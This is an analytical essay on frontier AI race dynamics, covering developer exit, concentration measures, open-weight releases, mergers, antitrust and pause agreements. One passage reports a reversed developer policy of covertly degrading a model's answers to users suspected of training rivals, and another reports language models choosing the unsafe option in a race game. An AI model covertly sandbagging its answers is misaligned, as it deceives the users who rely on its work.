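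The paper's title overstates the evidence for the result about falling behind, which comes from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation. For a participant who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced those odds by about 26%. This second estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's first choice. The effect also reverses for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

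In this experiment, a setback affected only the player who had it, so an unsafe winner could not hurt the loser. Each player also had only one rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to three, four and five players, but used language models instead of people. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races against copies of themselves. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe.

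| Model | 3 players (%) | 4 players (%) | 5 players (%) | When leading (%) | In the middle (%) | When last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84 | 87 | 84 | 84 | 85 | 87 |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, and the choice of model affected the results far more than the number of players did. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, but when the researchers told it to play a risk-seeking executive, it did so more often when it was ahead. They point out that unsafe players move faster and so become leaders, which could explain the reversal.

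These races are weak evidence about firms. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an extra rival. Language models may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and GPT-5-nano 17%.

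A better test of exit would start with three human players, keep the payoffs per round fixed and remove one player halfway through. The researcher could then give the removed player's progress to the leader in some races and to the trailing player in others.

### When a survivor gains the leaver's resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a transfer can lower or raise the risk, depending on which firm gains the resources. In the example with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the runner-up's exit lowered the risk from 75% to 37.5% when nobody gained its resources. If those resources raise the leader's capability to 1.1, the lead becomes 0.7 and the risk falls to 12.5%. If they raise the third firm's capability to 0.8 instead, the lead is only 0.1 and the risk rises to 87.5%. The exit makes the race more dangerous whenever the new runner-up is closer to the leader than the old one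 was.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the race as safe as one likes, because the developer then has the resources both to win and to be careful. A leader that takes over a rival's data centres gets a comparable advantage. But an exit may release chips onto the market and make compute cheaper for everyone. Jensen and colleagues show that cheaper compute reduces safety if making more powerful systems safe takes enough extra work.

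Both results depend on the leader using its advantage for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to, so it uses its entire lead for precautions. A real developer could instead use the lead to win customers or raise money for the next model. Gan finds a partial offset of this kind when safety research becomes more productive. Racing laboratories respond by going faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

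Gan's model is less useful for studying transfers of compute between firms. Suppose one of three laboratories leaves and each survivor gets 50% more compute. Under Gan's equations, the survivors would cut the share of compute they use for research from 11% to about 7%, do the same amount of research as before and finish on the same date. They would use the extra chips to serve customers, even though customers bring them no income in the model. The result would be the same if one survivor got all the chips. Extra compute speeds up the race only if a laboratory already devotes as much compute as it can to research, as in the cases with four and five laboratories. To study these transfers, a modeller would need to add revenue from customers.

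A transfer to the leader also leaves the other survivors further behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model this is harmless, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But if people who fall behind take more risks, and a laggard's system can also cause a disaster, part of the transfer's benefit disappears. The danger would be greatest when the laggards still think they can catch up.

### When rivals catch one another's mistakes

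None of these models includes a way for rivals to make one another safer. In practice, a competitor's researchers might test a newly released AI system, find a dangerous flaw and warn its developer in time. The competitor's exit would then remove this safety check as well as some of the competitive pressure.

A simple extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each rival independently has a probability q of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause a disaster. With an enmity of 1, the average risk with n firms becomes

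n/(n + 1) · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

Losing a randomly chosen firm now raises the average risk if q is greater than 1/n². This threshold is 11% with three firms and 4% with five. The effect again depends on which firm leaves. If the runner-up leaves a five-firm race, the wider lead outweighs the lost checks unless q is above 20%. If the fourth or fifth firm leaves, the lead doesn't change, so the exit is harmful if there was even a small chance that the firm would have caught a flaw.

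Checks can also make firms less careful. In the earlier example, after the runner-up has left, the leader has a capability of 0.9, its remaining rival has a capability of 0.4, and enmity is 0.8. Without checks, the leader's safety level is 0.625. If each firm has a 10% chance of catching the other's flaw, cutting corners becomes less dangerous, so the rival is more willing to do it to win. The leader has to lower its safety level to about 0.51 to stay ahead, and the chance of a disaster rises from 37.5% to 44%. Strong checks would still help, since a 50% chance of catching the flaw would reduce the risk to 25%. A modeller who includes checks should therefore let firms anticipate them when choosing how careful to be.

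## Checking the predictions against the industry's record

Testing a forecast of concentration requires knowing which firms it covers, what it measures and by what date it should come true. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which one model, GPT-4, was far ahead. At the end of that year, OpenAI's products had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's, which also ran on GPT-4, had 30%, and Google's had 7%. By October 2024, fourteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, according to *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. By November, the number was sixteen.

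The count of sixteen exaggerates the change because it uses a fixed threshold. A laboratory that has passed the original GPT-4 stays past it however far the leaders move ahead. In the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used, the chance that users prefer one model's answer to another's depends on the difference in scores, Δ:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The best model in November 2024 was rated 154 points above the original GPT-4, so it would have beaten GPT-4 71% of the time. A laboratory whose best model was only slightly better than GPT-4 was therefore well behind the frontier.

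A better test is to count the developers within a fixed distance of the current leader. Raman and colleagues did this with later data from the same ranking, now called LM Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4, and the number within 200 points rose by a factor of 1.4. The field of public models did become more crowded, but by less than a jump from one to sixteen suggests.

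### Reasons to expect concentration and to doubt it

Korinek and Vipra still warned in 2024 that the market could concentrate. They compared it to early digital platform markets, where many firms entered and lost money for years until only one or a few remained. Large platforms benefited from economies of scale and scope, users who attracted other users, data that improved the product, and customers' reluctance to switch. AI also has what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster, so its lead may grow.

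They also gave reasons for doubt. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when other people join. User data is also not the main source of better models. If its benefits diminish quickly enough, a lagging firm may gain more from extra data than the leader does.

The cost of training could matter more than any of these. Spending on compute for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

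A rough check is to compare growth in AI revenue with growth in training costs. One estimate put the generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 online essay for investors, cites an estimate of $175 billion a year for AI revenue, about 58 times as much. Training costs would have risen about 30-fold over those three years if the old trend had continued. On these figures, the market could pay for about twice as many frontier training runs as in 2023. However, the two revenue estimates may not cover the same products, and developers' spending may have grown faster than the old trend.

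### Three developers in March, ten in July

On 23 March 2026, the blog Cross Entropy declared that the number of frontier developers had fallen from five to three in six weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind remained, while Apple, xAI and Meta had supposedly left. Three exits from a group of five would leave two, so Apple was presumably never one of the five. Apple had agreed to pay about $1 billion a year to use Google's Gemini in its assistant, Siri, instead of building its own frontier model, which is closer to staying out of the race than to leaving it.

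The case against Meta was that it had delayed a model code-named Avocado and discussed licensing Gemini. According to the blog post, Meta could regain its place if Avocado came out by May and was competitive. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). The Decoder reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Muse Spark had closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, although it was weaker at tasks that require an AI agent.

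Meta released another version in September, in the same week as announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)). In October it introduced a stronger series, Muse Wonder. Although Meta was supposed to leave the race, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 53, from OpenAI, a supposed survivor (Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026)).

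xAI had lost nine of its eleven co-founders, but it was still training its next model, Grok 5. Under its new name, SpaceXAI, it released Grok 4.5 in July, with help from the coding-tool company Cursor (Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed in August (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). The laboratory had not caught up, though. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Elon Musk conceded in November that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was weaker than Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 and had still not appeared in early December.

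A delay and an exit look the same at first, so a modeller should decide in advance how long to wait before counting a developer as having exited. Under one possible rule, a developer has exited if it has no training run under way and has gone a year without releasing a model within a set distance of the leader's. Neither Meta nor xAI had exited by that rule in March.

Forecasters can also give probabilities, which can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If Meta had not left by October, a forecast that gave an 80% chance of its leaving would score 0.64, and one that gave 20% would score 0.04. A model of exit should at least score better than a forecast that no firm leaves.

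The failure of the March claim doesn't show that exits are rare, because the period is too short and the firms too few to rule out a high rate of exit. If each of the five developers had a 4% monthly hazard of leaving, or a 38% chance of leaving within a year, there would still be a 26% chance of seeing no exits between late March and mid-October.

By July, *The Warring States Period* counted five credible American developers and ten large ones worldwide. The other five were Mistral in France and DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. The essay's author had expected training costs to concentrate the industry and admitted underestimating how willing investors were to finance challengers. DeepSeek had raised more than $7 billion, Zhipu $4 billion and Moonshot $2 billion. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could fund repeated attempts from their other businesses.

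SpaceX also earned money from its rivals. Besides its lease to Anthropic, it rented chips to Alphabet for $920 million a month, and the two deals together were worth about $26 billion a year. The chips strengthen the leaders, but the rent can also pay for the laggard's next attempt to catch up, so a modeller should account for both.

In late November, Parekh and Pejic each described a race between two firms. Within about eight months, commentators had counted three, ten and two serious competitors. Firms' positions changed over that period, but much of the difference came from how far behind the leader commentators allowed a serious competitor to be.

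Some apparent entrants were also already active in 2024, when Korinek and Vipra listed Moonshot, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team. Other firms did enter or return. Tunguz, an investor, describes how the lead in open-model use passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot, before releases by Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the shares of use again. In August 2026, Minevich wrote that Meta's retreat from open models had left the field to China. Meta then released the weights of a version of Muse Spark in October, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

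### Measures that disagree

The evidence on concentration depends heavily on what one measures.

| Measure | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | GPT-4 products had 69% of spending in 2023; Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 60% of AI revenue in summer 2026 | Still concentrated, with a new leader |
| Use on OpenRouter | Effective number of developers rose 2.7 times from January 2025 to August 2026 | Less concentrated |
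| Ownership of compute | Five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025 | More concentrated |
| Scores of public models | Developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4 times from July 2024 to September 2026 | Less concentrated |
| Unreleased models | No comparable scores | Unknown |

The 60% is a rough figure that compares the two firms' annualised revenue of $105 billion in August with the July estimate of $175 billion for AI as a whole. The effective number of developers is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. The five-firm industry with an HHI of 2,658 therefore has 3.8 effective developers. For use on OpenRouter, the effective number rose to 2.7 times its earlier level, which means the HHI fell by 63%.

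Usage on OpenRouter has shifted heavily towards Chinese developers. American models carried about 70% of its traffic in mid-2025 and 30% a year later, according to Minevich. In July 2026, the five most used models came from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot. Even among American firms using the platform, Chinese models handled 58% of the text.

But OpenRouter cautions that its rankings cover only traffic through its own service and don't measure users or spending. Some models use more text than others to do the same task. TBPN Digest (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of the world's language-model use at only 1% to 2%. Many businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the figures also leave out consumer products such as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

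OpenRouter's chart of developers can also mislead a modeller. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) explains that the chart shows the nine largest developers each week and combines the rest as "Others". If this group has 20% of use, it adds 400 points to the HHI when treated as one firm but only 40 when it consists of ten equal firms. A developer that slips to tenth place appears to have no use that week, which could look like an exit.

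Measuring spending instead of text changes the result even on the same platform. Anthropic's 12% share of text contributes 144 points to the HHI, while its roughly 50% share of spending contributes about 2,500. These shares imply that customers paid about seven times as much per unit of text from Anthropic as from other developers.

Public scores have a different gap, since they leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves. If a follower matches the leader's public model after some months, its true lag is

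true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose the leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it. Three months after that release, the follower releases an equally good model that it finished one month before. The public lag is three months, but the true lag is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. If internal models speed up research, as in Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop, the leader could pull ahead for some time before anyone outside noticed.

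### How use can spread while the frontier narrows

A market can become less concentrated by usage even as fewer firms can do the hardest work. Suppose customers need 80 units of ordinary work and 20 units of hard work. At first, two firms can do both kinds, and they split the market equally at a price of 1 per unit. Later, only one of them keeps up with the hard work. Eight other firms learn to do the ordinary work for 0.1 per unit and take all of it in equal shares, and the second original firm leaves the market.

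| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the market | 2 | 9 |
| Firms able to do hard work | 2 | 1 |
| HHI by amount of work | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| HHI by spending | 5,000 | 5,204 |

In this invented example, the leader now does 20% of the work but receives 71% of the money. The market would seem to be opening up if judged by use alone, but would look like a monopoly if judged by the hardest tasks. Anthropic's position on OpenRouter has the same pattern.

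Rankings based on users' votes may miss such a split. If most users ask questions that all the leading models can answer, the votes will be close even if only one model can complete a difficult research project. The crowding in LM Arena is therefore better evidence about ordinary work than about the most demanding tasks.

### Catching up and specialising

Simple models of exit often assume that a firm which falls behind stays behind, and that all firms sell the same thing. Raman and colleagues tested both assumptions with ratings of 422 AI models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%.

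The further a developer trailed in a category, such as coding or mathematics, the more its next model tended to improve there. A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. Ten of the twelve developers showed this pattern. Copying could explain some of this catching up, but so could a developer's own work on its weaknesses.

The calculation allows each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category, so the 4.8 points mainly show that unusually large gaps tend to shrink, not that a laggard closes half its gap with every release. Even if its unusually large gaps shrink, a developer could remain behind the leader indefinitely.

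To measure specialisation, Raman and colleagues took the results of each developer's best model at a given date and subtracted the developer's overall strength and the difficulty of each category, which left a profile of the developer's relative strengths and weaknesses. Google and Meta, for example, were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and weaker at coding and mathematics. Across all developers, the profiles were about as similar as they would be if the strengths had been shuffled at random, so competition had not pushed everyone towards the same product.

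Some differences lasted, with 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category staying on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall strength would suggest. But the differences between categories grew at first and then shrank. Specialisation may therefore protect a smaller developer from a larger one for a while, but a modeller shouldn't assume this protection is permanent. A difference in ratings may also be too small for customers to pay for.

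### Opening a model when behind

A laggard can also change the race by giving its model away. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models this choice. Each developer cares about its lead over its best rival, or its distance behind that rival. Opening its model adds δ to a developer's progress, because outsiders improve the model and the developer's reputation may help it recruit. Its rivals also learn from the model. The developer gains from opening if δ exceeds the resulting rise in its best rival's position.

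Suppose three developers have positions of 10, 9 and 5, and each would gain 1 by opening its model. If the last developer opened its model, it would move to 6, while the leader would learn little and move only to 10.2. This would narrow the gap between them by 0.8, so the last developer opens its model. If the leader opened its model instead, the second developer would learn a lot and move to 11. The leader would also move to 11 and lose its lead, so it keeps its model closed.

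Meta's record fits this account fairly well. Korinek and Vipra argue that when Meta released the first Llama model in 2023, it was so far behind that releasing models openly was the only way to matter in the market. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when it had nearly caught up. It opened a version of that model on 15 October, three days after announcing the stronger Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives a different reason, that everyone should be free to run advanced models. The licence limits commercial use, so Meta may still hope to earn money from the model.

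For a model of exit, the important effect of releasing a free AI model is on other firms. The release lets new developers start closer to the frontier, but it also reduces what customers will pay for a slightly better AI model. It can therefore both bring in new firms and drive out a medium-sized developer that sells access to its models. Mladenovic and colleagues don't include prices or exits, so a modeller would have to add both.

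### Signs of a badly fitted model

A wrong market boundary can by itself make a market look more concentrated. In the 2023 figures, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google contribute 2,470 points to the HHI as three separate firms. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as one firm because both sold GPT-4, they and Google contribute 4,810. Both choices are defensible, but a modeller who uses one definition at the start of a period and the other at the end will find a trend that did not occur. Counting Apple as a frontier developer only when it signs a licence with Google creates a similar error.

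A lack of entry is another warning sign in a model. Without entry, the number of firms can only fall or stay the same, so the model cannot produce a more crowded field like the one in LM Arena, and every departure is permanent. A modeller could instead let outside companies enter when the expected prize covers their costs, and let a firm return after a failed AI model if it has a backer.

A close fit to current market shares is not evidence for a model if the modeller chose the parameters to match them. In the lottery contest, any set of shares will fit perfectly if each firm's unit cost is proportional to 1 minus its share. The costs used earlier for firms A to E came from this rule, which is acceptable for an example but is not evidence about a real industry. A proper test would estimate costs from other evidence, such as chip prices, or fit the model to one year and predict a later one.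 With costs fixed at their 2023 values, the contest would predict no change in shares. But Anthropic, which was too small in 2023 to have its own entry in the spending figures, had more revenue than OpenAI less than three years later.

A prediction can also come true for reasons other than the one its author gave. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, predicted that many more companies would produce frontier models if developers could no longer make much progress by training on more data with more compute. The field of public models did become more crowded, but that doesn't confirm the prediction unless this kind of scaling had also stopped working. SpaceX was still pursuing it in April 2026, when it was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Copying, cheap open models and generous investors could have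 produced the same crowding, and each would have different consequences if it ended.

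## Judging a rescue, a merger or a limit on the number of developers

Suppose an official learns that Firm C in the hypothetical five-firm industry is about to run out of money. The official can let it close, let the leader buy it, steer its assets to a smaller rival or a public project, or support it with public money. These choices rank differently in different models, and each ranking depends on assumptions the official should examine first.

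### Four choices

C is third in revenue, but suppose it has the second-best model. The earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model then applies, with A at a capability of 0.9, C at 0.7, D at 0.4, and B and E further behind. Acquiring C's resources would raise A's capability to 1.1 or D's to 0.8. The table measures speed as the leader's capability minus its safety level. A buyer keeps C's customers, but if C closes, they move to the remaining firms in proportion to each firm's size.

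| Choice | Leader's speed | Chance of a disaster (%) | HHI by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| C closes and its resources leave the race | 0.275 | 37.5 | 3,367 |
| A buys C | 0.225 | 12.5 | 3,858 |
| D buys C | 0.775 | 87.5 | 3,018 |
| The government keeps C in the race | 0.65 | 75 | 2,658 |

A sale to the leader gives the slowest and safest race here, but also the most concentrated market. Other models don't support this ranking. In Polborn's model, five evenly matched firms are slightly safer than four, so the official should keep C in the race. In Gan's main case, four and five laboratories are equally dangerous.

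Closure halves the risk only because C is the runner-up and nobody in the race gets its resources. The second condition is unlikely to hold, because C's cloud provider would rent the chips to someone else and other laboratories would hire the researchers. An official who does nothing therefore accepts whatever transfer of resources the market produces, which could be close to a sale to A.

The case for selling C to A, the leader, depends on what A does with a longer lead. If A kept its safety level at 0.25 after the purchase, the chance of a disaster would stay at 75% and A's speed would rise to 0.85, the fastest of all. The official could approve the sale on condition that A takes more care, but would then have to enforce that condition against a stronger company.

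A sale to D looks dangerous because A cuts its precautions when a rival gets close. If A's safety level didn't depend on its lead, the sale would do no harm in this model. Giving the assets to a public project avoids the problem if the project always takes full precautions. A project with a capability of 0.8 would then have a negative score, so A could ignore it and the risk would be the same as if C had closed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a cautious public project. In their model, speed improves a developer's chance of being first but doesn't guarantee it, so a slow project can still win. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. This conclusion requires the project to stay cautious when it falls behind, which a government worried about a foreign rival might not allow. C's researchers would also have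 to agree to work for the project.

Supporting C keeps the market least concentrated, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources improves safety only when there are few firms. The same subsidy could therefore help in a two-firm race but do harm in a six-firm race.

Support for one firm also affects the others. In the 30% slump described earlier, C lost $0.5 billion a year until D left, then made a profit. If D expects the government to keep C in business, it has less reason to wait for C to leave, so rescuing C may drive D out. If D has a committed backer too, neither firm leaves, and the two backers together have to cover losses of $3.1 billion a year as long as the slump lasts.

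A government could also cap the number of developers before any of them fails. The economist Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and progress. In Gan's main case, a cap that cuts the number of laboratories from five to four achieves nothing, while one that cuts it from three to two achieves about a third of what a common rule on research would achieve with all three still in the race. A national cap would leave foreign developers free to enter.

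### The dispute over consolidation and power

Those who favour fewer developers argue that a firm with no close rivals can be careful without being overtaken. Their opponents mostly accept that racing is dangerous, but think concentrated control is dangerous too.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how market power could become political power. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, and security concerns lead them to partner with the state. A few of them then control services that whole economies need, and can punish a country or a company by denying it access. Carvalho presents this outcome as extreme and unlikely, and notes that it depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading models.

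That condition matters because a customer cut off by the leader loses only the difference in value between the leader's model and the next-best one. Suppose a government gets benefits worth 100 from A's model, 90 from C's and 60 from D's. If A cut it off, the government would lose 10 while C is independent and 40 after A buys C. So the wide gap that gives A room for caution in Armstrong and colleagues' model also gives A power over its customers. An official can't give A that room for caution without also giving it that power, unless something other than competition limits what A may do.

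A defender of consolidation could reply that governments still have plenty of power over developers. In June 2026, a single export-control order made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. Two firms are also easier to inspect than ten. But the government could accept the loss of Anthropic's models partly because other companies sold good ones. The same order would do much more harm to a government with only one supplier.

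The two sides also disagree about mistakes. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. With one developer, there is a 10% chance that every customer has the flaw. With five developers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all five models are flawed is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 41%. Having more developers is safer if the harm occurs only when all of them fail together, and more dangerous if one flawed system can cause a catastrophe. If all five train their models the same way and make the same mistakes, the extra developers give little protection against a shared failure. Corrigan thinks American developers were already close to this because they had all concentrated on building ever-larger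 language models.

Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from many people being able to find and correct errors, as in medicine and aviation. As an example of a firm with too much control, Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust official has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI.

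The other side's best reply is that finding errors doesn't require more developers in the race. Independent evaluators could test a single developer's models if the law gave them access. Konwinski proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough compute for outside scientists to work at the frontier, though with a smaller budget than the largest laboratories. This is partly compatible with the reply, because the commons could add people who look for mistakes without adding another full competitor. However, any capability research it published would help laggards catch up.

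### Waiting until the industry has concentrated

An official who can't settle this dispute may prefer to wait. Beraja and Buera give the most careful argument for waiting. They study a government that can subsidise small firms but can't correct every other fault in the market. In some cases, the best policy is no subsidy, even if the industry is certain to concentrate. In others, the government should promise to do whatever it takes to promote competition if the industry becomes too concentrated, but not intervene before then.

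This works best when large firms have such a big cost advantage that small ones stay only for the chance of becoming large. The small firms' decisions today depend on how they expect the industry to develop, so a believable promise about later policy can correct early decisions too. If small firms also compete for customers in the meantime, their current profits matter and the government has to spread its subsidies more evenly over the industry's life.

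For example, suppose two large developers remain. A new firm would lose $1 billion a quarter, with a 2% chance per quarter of becoming a third large developer worth $40 billion. Its expected gain is 0.02 × 40 = $0.8 billion a quarter, so it stays out. A subsidy of $0.2 billion a quarter is just enough to bring it in. A third large developer would take 50 quarters on average to emerge with one subsidised firm, and ten with five. Ignoring interest, the expected cost is $10 billion either way, so a government that waited could still get a third developer fairly quickly by subsidising several firms.

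The argument fails if the leaders have pulled too far ahead by then. Suppose they use their AI to speed up their research, and a new firm's chance of success falls to 0.5% a quarter. The subsidy then has to be $0.8 billion a quarter for each firm. With five firms, it takes ten years on average for one to succeed, and the expected cost is $160 billion. If the lead is impossible to overtake, no subsidy to small firms will work. Beraja and Buera's model also leaves out the chance of a catastrophe while the government waits.

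The promise may not be believable either, because, as Beraja and Buera point out, a government may break it when the required subsidies are very large. If the government can't commit, it has to give some support early, although most of the money should still come later. Carvalho's argument implies a further problem, since a dominant developer could use its political power to stop the government from helping new rivals.

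In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem because there were at least five frontier laboratories, which kept overtaking one another on benchmarks (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). His remarks give a reason to wait, but Beraja and Buera's result also requires a commitment to act if the number of laboratories falls, which simply declining to intervene does not include.

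Corrigan opposes waiting because it could let large technology companies entrench their position, and cites the telephone company AT&T as an example. In 1956, an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free. Later innovation that built on those patents rose by 15% in fields outside telecommunications. This is evidence that late action can work. But AT&T had also kept inventions such as the answering machine off the market because they threatened its business, so waiting did harm. A late remedy could be harder in AI, where a lead depends on staff, chips and unpublished methods as well as patents.

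### What merger law would allow

Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

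In the five-firm industry, the HHI would rise by 1,200 points if A bought C, 750 if B did, 360 if D did and 240 if E did. All four purchases exceed the threshold, so the official can't use the test to identify the best buyer. If C closed instead and its customers moved to the other four firms in proportion to their market shares, the HHI would rise by 709 points, more than if D or E bought it, yet a closure needs no approval.

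The guidelines partly deal with this through a defence for failing firms. C would have to show that it would soon be unable to pay its debts, that it had little prospect of reorganising, and that it had tried and failed to find a less harmful buyer. The last condition favours D, E or a company from outside the industry over A. An official should ask early whether C has approached them, because a firm with only a few weeks of cash may not have time to do so.

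The leader could avoid much of this by hiring C's researchers without buying the company. American merger law covers purchases of shares and assets, and companies have to report large ones in advance. Hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't trigger that duty, although the agencies can still investigate. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, then cleared it. The HHI by revenue doesn't help assess such a deal, because C keeps its customers at first and the index doesn't change when its research team leaves.

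### Whether developers may agree to slow down

If the official wants a slower race, an agreement among the existing developers might achieve it without any of them exiting. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why such an agreement is legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one of these.

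Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a developer would still face years of litigation and might have to pay three times the damages.

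A pause that each firm chooses independently raises little legal concern because it involves no agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* describes something close to this, with each firm stopping because it can see that the other has stopped. But when racing and stopping are both equilibria, firms need to know what their rivals expect, and talking about it could become evidence of an agreement. Felstead warns that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause more likely to last also make an illegal agreement easier to prove. Separate contracts between each firm and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one firm's failed test could still stop another firm's work.

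*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's laboratory in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's had said that his company wouldn't wait for one.

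Some officials and smaller developers suspect that an antitrust exemption would protect the leading companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, and the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere called the plan a cartel. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports both reactions and describes a Senate bill that would exempt some cooperation on safety. By October, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

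Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for less ambitious cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan notes that under a 1980s framework for joint research, the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. In Gan's model, an agreed limit on research differs from an ordinary limit on output because it frees compute for serving customers. Customers would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

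### The White House Accord

The American government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The one-page text mentions possible future laws but sets no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

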